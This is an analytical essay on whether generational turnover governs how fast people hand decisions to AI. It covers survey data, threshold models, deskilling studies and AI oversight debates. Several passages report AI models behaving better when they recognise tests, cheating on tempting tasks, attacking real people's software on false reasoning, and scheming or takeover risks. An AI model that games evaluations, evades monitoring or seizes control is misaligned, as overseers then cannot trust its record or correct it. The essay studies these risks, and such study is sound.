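People who already trust AI are more likely to start using it, so higher trust among users does not show that using AI builds trust. Users who lose confidence may stop and then appear in surveys as non-users, which could hide the loss of trust after mistakes that Dietvorst and colleagues found in the laboratory. A panel study that followed the same people from their first use could separate these explanations.

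People are also more willing to let AI help with decisions than make them. In a survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26 percent would let it assist with parole decisions. Fewer would let it decide alone. In YouGov's survey, 55 percent of respondents said they definitely would not let AI represent them in a legal dispute without human oversight.

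### Agents that buy and send messages

People who use personal agents can go from getting AI advice to letting AI act for them without ever deciding to hand over decisions. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. The head of ChatGPT's consumer business had told *Fortune* that reaching a wider public would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency. OpenAI now says its GPT-6.2 Sol model handles harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra.

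Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's rival agent, Muse, books, buys and negotiates for its users. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The two countries have roughly 300 million adults, and only about 600,000 people reach adulthood there in that time. Even if all of them had joined, they would make up only about 6 percent of Muse's users.

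The number of accounts does not show how many decisions people hand over. Someone may set up an agent, ask it for restaurant tips and never let it pay for anything. A YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted with the payments company Visa, suggests that many would start cautiously. Forty-two percent said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. Of this group, 81 percent would not let it spend more than $100 without permission, and 48 percent set the limit at $25 or less.

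On Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, a user with a $25 limit is an observer of purchases below it and an approver of those above it. If she raises the limit to $100 after a few months without trouble, she hands over many more decisions at once. A company could have the same effect on millions of users by raising the limit it suggests when they sign up.

Willingness to let an AI agent buy things is similar across the three younger generations and lower among baby boomers, rather than falling steadily with age. EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* breaks down the same YouGov survey by generation. The share at least somewhat likely to allow it was 47 percent for Generation Z, 48 percent for millennials, 45 percent for Generation X and 33 percent for baby boomers. If each generation kept its present view, replacing baby boomers with people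 like today's youngest adults would raise the overall share by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

Answers also depend heavily on the question. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 322 American consumers in January and found that at most 11 percent would let AI make purchase decisions, even for products such as household supplies, while 31 percent would let it narrow down the choices. Someone who tells an agent to reorder her usual detergent lets it make the purchase, but she has still chosen the detergent. Many of the 42 percent may have had this kind of purchase in mind.

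### Who decides inside an organisation

An employee can choose to draft her emails with AI, but people higher up, who tend to be older, usually decide whether AI will approve loans or set drug doses. If leaders resist AI because of their age, we would expect them to use it less than junior staff do.

The opposite is true in the United States. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports how many employees at each level use AI frequently, which Gallup defines as at least a few times a week:

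| Level | 2023 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 51% |
| Managers | 15% | 36% |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 26% |

Part of the difference comes from the kind of work people do. Leaders spend much of their time writing and planning at a desk, where today's AI tools are most useful. Gallup found that in late 2025, 66 percent of employees whose jobs could be done from home used AI at least occasionally, compared with 32 percent of other employees. But even within organisations that provide AI tools, a February 2026 Gallup survey found that 67 percent of leaders used AI frequently, compared with 46 percent of individual contributors.

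Messeri argues that senior people risk less by trying something controversial, which may explain some of the remaining difference. YouGov found that 21 percent of adults under 30 had submitted AI's work as their own, about twice the share among all adults. Some of them may have hidden their use of AI because they expected disapproval, and others because they were breaking a rule.

Managers also affect how much their staff use AI. Gallup found that in organisations that have adopted AI, 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44 percent of other employees. Managers may be more supportive where AI already works well, so their support may not have caused the whole difference. But the gap is larger than the one between the youngest and oldest workers in Pew's survey, and managers can become more supportive without generational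 turnover.

Many employees take no part in the decision to adopt AI. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2025, 37 percent of American employees said their organisation had introduced AI to improve its work, and 23 percent did not know whether it had (HR Grapevine, 2025). The share who did not know was 26 percent among individual contributors and 7 percent among leaders. By February 2026, 41 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI.

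None of these figures measures what leaders would let AI decide on the organisation's behalf. A hospital director may write all her speeches with AI and still insist that a doctor sign for every dose, because a court would hold the hospital responsible for a fatal one. She might need her board, the hospital's insurer and the medical regulator to agree before she could remove the signature, and doctors might consult their professional body before accepting the change, so any of these four could delay it.

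Turnover may have more influence on boards and professional bodies than among ordinary users. These groups are small and usually recruit people late in their careers, so replacing two or three members could change a vote. But change needn't take a generation, since many members serve fixed terms, and they can also change their minds when an insurer offers a lower premium or a rival hospital hands decisions to AI first.

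The people affected by a decision often have less say in whether AI makes it. In YouGov's June poll, 61 percent of American workers were firmly against having AI make layoff decisions about themselves or their colleagues, and 55 percent of all respondents ruled out letting it decide whether they got a job. Employers choose how to make these decisions, and an applicant who objects may have to give up the job. Unless laws or unions give such objections force, surveys of workers' willingness won't predict how soon employers use AI for hiring and layoffs.

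### Answers that people can check

How much people have to defer to AI also depends on whether they can check its answers. A mathematician who checks every step of an AI's proof has not deferred to the AI about whether the theorem is true, even if she could never have found the proof herself. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check the steps, and she mainly has to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

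People can still accept a proof that nobody has checked. A journal reviewer who is short of time may ask an AI whether the proof is correct and pass on its answer. She has then deferred to the AI in a field where she could have checked the work herself.

Most decisions are harder to check than a proof. A hospital can find out whether a dosing program works well by comparing results over hundreds of patients, but not from a single dose. A shopper can see what her AI agent paid for a flight, but not the cheaper flight it overlooked. If the hospital's directors ask an AI whether to expand the cancer ward or the maternity ward, they will never see how the other choice would have turned out. The answer also depends on how they weigh the needs of different patients, which no record of past accuracy can settle.

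People's willingness to hand a task to AI isn't closely related to how easily they could check the result. Anyone can tell whether a plane has landed safely, yet 65 percent of YouGov's respondents said they definitely would not fly on one piloted by AI without human oversight. The danger evidently matters more to them than how easy the result is to check, and passengers must decide whether to board before they know the result.

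Choosing a candidate in an election is a very hard decision to check, because voters disagree about what a good result would be. Verasight's *2026 Client Omnibus Survey* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help them choose one in the midterm elections. The share who were very or somewhat comfortable was 35 percent among adults under 30, 48 percent among those aged 30 to 49, 38 percent among those aged 50 to 64 and 22 percent among those 65 and over. The age groups are small, and the question was about help rather than a final decision. But if turnover should matter most in moral and political judgement, Planck's account does not easily explain why adults under 30 were less comfortable than those aged 30 to 64.

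## Would a handover paced by turnover come too late or too early?

A handover paced by turnover could come too late or too early, because retirements change how willing a profession is to defer to AI without making the AI any better. For routine decisions that people can check and undo, waiting for a new generation would probably do more harm than good. But a generation used to good results from ordinary tools might be too quick to give AI systems power that nobody could take back. Some forecasters expect AI companies to face the choice of whether to grant such power within about a year, long before turnover changes who makes it.

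### A threshold for handing over

Let q be the chance that the AI decides well, B the gain if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't, both compared with leaving the decision to people. On average, handing over is worth

qB − (1 − q)L

This is above zero when

q > L / (L + B)

The AI needs only a better than even chance of deciding well if the loss would be as large as the gain, but that chance must exceed 90% if the loss would be nine times the gain.

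Suppose a hospital is considering letting the dosing program set doses without a doctor's signature. Here q is the chance that the program will do better than the doctors over the coming years. If the program gets 95 percent of doses right, that doesn't make q 0.95, because the doctors might get 97 percent right, or the program's rare mistakes might be far worse than theirs.

Being able to reverse the decision lowers the bar. Say the loss would be nine times the gain, but the hospital has an 80 percent chance of noticing a bad program after only a tenth of the harm. If the gain is 1, the expected loss from a bad program falls from 9 to

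0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.52

and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 2.52/3.52, or about 0.72. Most of the remaining loss comes from the one-in-five chance that nobody notices, so the hospital would gain more from better monitoring than from a faster way of switching the program off.

Waiting can have a cost of its own. If things would get worse by C while people kept the decision, perhaps because the hospital was losing doctors, the condition becomes

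q > (L − C) / (L + B)

With a loss of 9, a gain of 1 and a C of 2, the threshold is 0.7. If C equaled the loss, the threshold would be zero, and the hospital should hand over even to a program that would probably fail.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if people learn from it. Suppose q is 0.95, the gain of 1 is spread evenly over ten years, and a one-year trial would show for certain whether the program is good. Handing over now is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. Running the trial first and handing over only if the program passes is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, since the trial uses up one of the ten years. So the hospital should run the trial even though q is already above the threshold. It should skip the trial only if q is above about 0.99.

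Waiting a year for older doctors to retire delays the handover as much as a year-long trial would, but only the trial tests the program.

### When willingness and quality come apart

Planck was writing about a new scientific truth, so for him a slow change was a late one. A profession deciding whether to rely on AI doesn't know in advance that the new way is better, and its members retire on the same dates whether it is or not. In the earlier worked example, half of a profession accepts a method after about thirteen years. If the method is an AI program with a q of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.9, the profession loses something in each of those years. If q is only 0.8, handing over is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so each newcomer who defers to the program makes things worse.

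The quality of AI can also change much faster than a profession does. One update might raise a program's q from 0.8 to 0.95, and a later one might lower it again. Doctors may go on approving or refusing its doses out of habit, depending on how reliable the program was when they trained.

### The cost of keeping people in charge

The most developed argument against waiting concerns the companies that build AI. In a February 2026 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that avoiding deference to AI becomes less competitive and less feasible as AI improves. They suggest that AIs about as capable as the best human experts might run more than thirty times faster than people. A research project that takes people thirty days might take AIs one. If people need ten more days to check the result, the project takes eleven days, while a rival that skips the check finishes in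 one. Faster AI would hardly help the company that checks, because checking takes up nearly all of its time.

Greenblatt and Stastny set demanding conditions for safely deferring to AIs. The AIs must not be *schemers*, which pretend to share people's aims while pursuing their own. They also need good judgement on questions whose answers are hard to judge, such as which safety research to pursue, and they must apply it rather than produce work that only looks good. They must accept correction from a chosen group of people, who would keep the long-run decisions about values.

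The essay suggests that a handover might be able to begin with AIs that have roughly the judgement of top human experts, because they could work on making their successors safer and wiser. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that these first AIs would manage the risks, if they are good enough, at over 90 percent, even if the company is only about a month ahead of its rivals. But the essay warns that deferring in a rush is hugely risky and that more time would be much better.

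When Greenblatt and Stastny argue for an early handoff, they mean early in the growth of AI's abilities. They want companies to defer to AIs that are just capable enough for the work, rather than wait until further training has made them far smarter than people, because weaker AIs are less likely to be schemers and easier to oversee. They worry that companies will keep training instead, because handing over sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model. Most of their objection to a delayed handoff would disappear if the company stopped making its models more capable in the meantime.

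The right moment also depends on how the handover might fail. If failures would show up quickly and do little harm, Redwood Research sees little reason to wait, since people and AIs can do the same work side by side and compare results. At the other extreme, a company with almost no time left might reasonably defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. In terms of the threshold, C is then almost as large as L. In the discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, one of the essay's authors defended a milder version of this. Kokotajlo agreed with much of it but objected to treating a handoff to untrustworthy AIs as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

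Kokotajlo has a point, because much of C depends on what other people choose to do. Suppose two companies would each wait for a q of 0.9 without a competitor, but accept 0.7 for fear of the other. Both may have calculated correctly, yet an agreement to wait would return both thresholds to 0.9. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such an agreement. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

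Waiting would still do some harm even without a race. Patients would keep dying of diseases that better decisions might have cured. A reader of Kokotajlo's post also argued that people can't be trusted with ever more destructive weapons for another few hundred years. That is a reason not to wait for centuries, but a much weaker one against a delay of ten years.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

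The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, predicts in *Types of Handoff to AIs* that most of the powerful people in charge of AI programs will hand off trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late. AIs might control their own data centres and be free to improve themselves, which would enable them to take over if they tried. Meanwhile, people elsewhere would insist on approving decisions long after their approval did little except slow things down.

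The group calls this a "hot take" and offers no data for it, but does give a reason such a period might be sensible. A growing charity's board may find a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to it or resist being fired, and still turn her down because she takes risks the board dislikes. Similarly, an honest and obedient AI could take a society somewhere its people don't want to go.

The threshold rule supports at least the first worry. If AIs took control and people couldn't get it back, L would be enormous, so q would have to be very close to 1. Making executives retire at 60 would probably not make that choice more careful. In ordinary work the loss is usually smaller and easier to undo, and slow turnover could delay a useful handover by years.

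The two predictions are in some tension. If it was too early for leaders to trust AIs that might not be trustworthy, it isn't obvious that everyone else should hurry to give those AIs more decisions. The AI Futures Project could reply that AIs able to seize power would gain little extra from setting drug doses, so requiring a doctor's signature protects nobody against a takeover. That seems right, but the doctor may still catch ordinary mistakes. Whether the requirement ends too late depends on how well the program chooses doses.

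### What resistance is good for

Most new methods are not improvements. Suppose three in ten are, and a profession adopts only the methods that pass a trial. If 90 percent of good methods and 10 percent of bad ones pass, the profession adopts 27 good methods and 7 bad ones from every hundred proposed, so about four in five of its new methods are improvements. If it adopted every method without a trial, seven in ten would be mistakes. Abandoning a bad method can take a long time, as the history of episiotomy shows.

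But resistance filters out bad methods only if the people resisting can be persuaded by good ones. A doctor who refuses every new method until she retires blocks good and bad methods alike, so the proportion of good ones among those adopted doesn't change. Her refusal only adds time, during which a bad method may fail elsewhere. Planck's opponents, as he described them, were like this doctor.

Kuhn thought stubbornness was useful for a different reason, because it gives scientists time to find out where an old framework fails. The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested a related idea by simulation in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists used whichever of two methods looked better so far and shared their results. When everyone saw everyone else's results, an unlucky early run could turn the whole community against the better method. Nobody then used it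 again, so the mistake went undiscovered. Communities learned more slowly but were right more often if members saw fewer of each other's results or started out with stubborn opinions. When both conditions held, the disagreement lasted too long.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea stayed out of favour until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it and turned out to be right.

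AI could fail in the opposite way, by looking good early on. If every hospital in a country adopted the same dosing program in the same month, none would be left for comparison, and a flaw that slightly raised deaths everywhere might be mistaken for the effect of a bad winter. If a tenth of hospitals left doses to their doctors, the country would give up about a tenth of the gain from a good program, but it could compare deaths in the two groups to find out if the program was flawed.

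A country can choose at random which hospitals hand decisions to AI first. This gives a better comparison than relying on stubborn doctors to hold out, because hospitals full of doubters probably differ from the others in many ways. The country can also end the comparison once the answer is clear, instead of waiting for the doubters to retire.

### Tests that the AI may recognise

The threshold rule is of little use to someone who can't estimate q. A hospital can estimate it for a dosing program by counting deaths and side effects. Estimating the chance that a capable AI agent would behave well with real power is much harder, because nobody can give it that power just to see what happens. Developers rely mainly on tests and on monitoring the agent's actions and written reasoning.

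The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that both are getting harder. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

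A model that considers this possibility isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, since it usually *is* being tested. The trouble is what its good behaviour then tells us. Suppose we think there is an 80 percent chance that a model is trustworthy, and a trustworthy model always passes a certain test. If an untrustworthy one would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises our estimate to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

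If an untrustworthy model usually recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82

With a threshold of 0.9, the first result would justify handing over decisions and the second would not, although the model did the same thing in both cases.

There is some evidence that recent models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. This was a few days' work on one rather artificial task,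 and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Anthropic looks for the same problem inside its models. Its analysis of internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company published little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much to discount the good results.

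Bad results are easier to interpret. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack the software of real people uninvolved in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence against a model even when its written reasoning treats the setting as a simulation.

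A longer wait would help only if people used it to get better evidence. Researchers could, for example, invent tests that models can't recognise as tests, or ways of reading a model's aims directly. Developers now replace their models within months, so a twenty-year record of good service would cover dozens of different systems, which is less impressive than the same record from one system. If a profession simply waited for its older members to leave, it would become more willing to trust AI without learning more about it.

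### A year or two against forty

Forecasts of AI progress have moved earlier during 2026, and the predicted dates fall well within the careers of people now in charge. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was slightly earlier again.

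By November the forecasters had moved on to a harder milestone, the point at which a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than the world's best human team working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. They were reacting to an estimate by METR, which measures AI's abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

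If careers last forty years, only about 3 percent of a profession will retire and be replaced between November 2026 and the end of 2027. So nearly everyone who has to decide how much to trust such AI researchers is already in the job.

These forecasters can be wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But even a large error wouldn't make turnover the main influence. If the milestone came ten years later, at the end of 2037, acceptance in the earlier worked example would have risen only from 30 to about 47 percent by then.

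An AI's ability to do a job is also different from permission to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies they call "normal" despite their enormous effects. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), arguing that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast society is transformed more than progress in AI's capabilities does. If AI designed a promising drug tomorrow, for example, clinical trials would still take years.

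Kapoor and colleagues think slowing down can give people time to shape a technology's effects, but that those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed end up blocking real improvements. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They also want to ask whether drug testing itself could be made faster. That would mean changing the rules, which the people now in charge could do.

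They also doubt that AI research is as close to automation as the forecasters believe. Most tests of whether AI can do research use tasks where success is easy to verify. They ran their own first trials on open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models.

One reply is that human bottlenecks last only as long as the work needs humans. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If AI can't yet do a task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This is a good answer to the claim that organisations will always need people's skills, but it doesn't address the need for permission or the time that some work takes. For example, an AI that could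 run a clinical trial perfectly would still have to wait to find out whether the patients survived.

Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, is closer to Kapoor and colleagues. He thinks the AI revolution could take a century and that society resists change more now than in earlier technological revolutions, partly because AI has given most people few tangible new goods. But Pew found that about half of American adults already use chatbots. People have been quick to try AI, while rebuilding hospitals, courts and companies around it seems to be slower.

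Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. But on the timing of a handover, the two views may mostly describe different places. An AI company can let its models run its research without a clinical trial and change its procedures in a week, while a hospital needs the agreement of insurers, regulators and courts. So AIs could be running much of the research inside a few companies while doctors elsewhere still sign for every dose, which is roughly the combination the AI Futures Project fears.

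### Going around the incumbents

Reluctant incumbents can delay a handover only while others can't go around them. Suppose a new accounting firm lets AI make nearly all its decisions, charges much less than its competitors, and starts with 1 percent of the market. If its share doubled every year, it would have more than half the market in the sixth year, even if no older accountant changed her mind or retired. Few firms grow that fast, but turnover in the worked example takes more than twice as long to reach that point.

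The firm that goes first may also be the one that has misjudged the risk. Imagine ten companies considering a handover that needs a q of 0.9, when the true figure is 0.8. Each company makes its own estimate and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly putting q above 0.9. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So one mistaken company is enough to start a premature handover, even if nine others are careful, and if it gains customers before the harm shows, the others will come under pressure to follow. The calculation assumes the companies make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading test, they would be more likely to be wrong together.

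Whether willing newcomers can get around the incumbents depends largely on the law. A start-up can't offer surgery without licensed surgeons, however good its AI, so the medical profession and its regulators can delay a handover of surgical decisions for as long as they agree to. A company that wants AI to write its software or answer its customers faces far fewer barriers. Companies that train AI models also have foreign rivals, which a national licence doesn't bind.

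Governments could close that gap by treaty, but each would need to believe that the other was complying. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that AIs might help, since suitable training could make them better than people at keeping promises. The United States and China might then rely on AIs to enforce an agreement that neither would trust the other's leaders to honour. That would itself be a trust handoff, made early to escape a dangerous race, and both governments would need good evidence that the AIs would keep their word.

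## Can people still check AI after a generation has worked with it?

Retirement removes the people in a profession who most resist AI, but also those who learned the work without it. A profession that waits for turnover to overcome this resistance could become willing to rely on AI just as it loses the ability to tell when the AI is wrong. This isn't inevitable, but in experiments people often learn less when AI does the work for them, and even experienced doctors miss many of its mistakes. There is much less evidence that professionals permanently lose skills they already had.

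### How oversight becomes nominal

*Meaningful oversight* is supervision by people with the skill, time, information and authority to notice and change a wrong AI decision. People can lose the ability to do or judge a task after a machine takes it over. This loss, called *deskilling*, can undermine oversight even if no rule changes.

A doctor who gets used to approving the dosing program's answers gets less practice at working out doses herself. At first she checks every answer, then only those for difficult patients, and then hardly any. Her own calculations become slower and less certain, so when the program suggests an odd dose, she assumes she has missed something and approves it. A trainee who joins the department a few years later has never worked out a dose for a real patient.

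If the program is good, the hospital has little reason to notice any of this, and practising without it seems a waste of time until the program fails.

Disuse can erode a profession's skills much faster than turnover does. If careers last forty years and every newcomer from now on trains with AI, half the profession in twenty years will still have learned without it. In the earlier example, where senior staff take up their posts at 50 and retire at 62, everyone in a senior post until 2051 will have started work before 2023, and some of them will remain until the early 2060s. But a doctor who learned to calculate doses in 2015 and stopped doing so in 2027 may not be much help in checking doses in 2040. If skills are lost mainly through disuse, a profession could lose one while nearly everyone who once had it is still working.

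### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer, mainly adenomas. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a program in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

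In the three months before the program arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the examinations they did without it over the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of patients, or 145 of 648. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, so retirement and poor training can't explain the fall.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists this among the published objections, along with differences between the two groups of patients. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before. The fall was largest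 in the clinics that had previously found the most, so part of it may have been a return to normal after results that were high by chance.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the program made them less attentive while they were using it, or something about the patients or the clinics had changed.

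A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate did not change significantly. It was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, but hardly any of the gain remained once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

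The Norwegian paper, which shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish one, suggests that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. This is plausible but unproven. The Norwegian study could also have missed a small loss, because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and they had up to two years of ordinary practice in which to improve.

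Colonoscopy is also a mild test, because the doctor still steers the camera and looks at every image. People who stop doing a task could lose more skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots in automated cockpits had become worse at skills they seldom practised, most clearly mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. Supervisors need much the same mental skills. A pilot who has lost them may still be able to hold a plane level but not notice that the autopilot is taking it to the wrong place.

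### Missing the AI's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The percentage of mammograms that readers rated correctly was:

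| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Real programs make far fewer mistakes than this one, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The table also compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, so it overstates the harm from wrong suggestions if the correct ones helped.

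Experience gave some protection, but we can't tell what kind of experience mattered. The most experienced radiologists had presumably spent much of their careers reading mammograms without AI. If that protected them, a radiologist who reads with AI for thirty years may end up no better at spotting its mistakes than a beginner is now.

People can also miss what an AI leaves out. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result makes sense if readers look less carefully where the AI has marked nothing.

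Training people to evaluate AI output critically may not be enough to stop them from following its errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower than the other half. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy in them was about 28 points lower. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

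It isn't clear that less experienced people always handle AI worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) calls the research on inexperience and automation bias inconclusive. Studies also disagree about who benefits from AI. In Norway, only the less experienced colonoscopists found more with AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of the same program in which experts' adenoma detection rate was 59.9 percent with AI and 47.3 percent without it, while non-experts showed no significant gain.

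### Learning the work with AI

The effect on people who are still learning is easier to test, because researchers can decide at random who gets help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a short pretest and then 11 fraction problems, on which half of them could ask GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for help. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. Those who had had the AI solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others.

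Most of the loss was among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less. The session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the experiment does not show a lasting loss.

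*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar split in a trial where developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a test of what they had learned. Developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored under 40 percent. The skills that suffered included reading code and finding faults in it, which programmers need to check an AI's work.

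Learning losses from AI use may take years to appear in full. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent, but their monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 percent, and the full drop emerged only after about two years. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so these estimates depend on how well the study accounts for other differences between AI users and the students they were compared with.

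Teachers and employers may not see the problem in people's work. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people's results with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. A hospital that judged trainees by the doses they approved with the program's help would probably make the same mistake.

Trattner cites a study that found no harm. People did better on a decision-making task with AI and no worse after losing it, though they hadn't learned anything from it.

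### The supply of future supervisors

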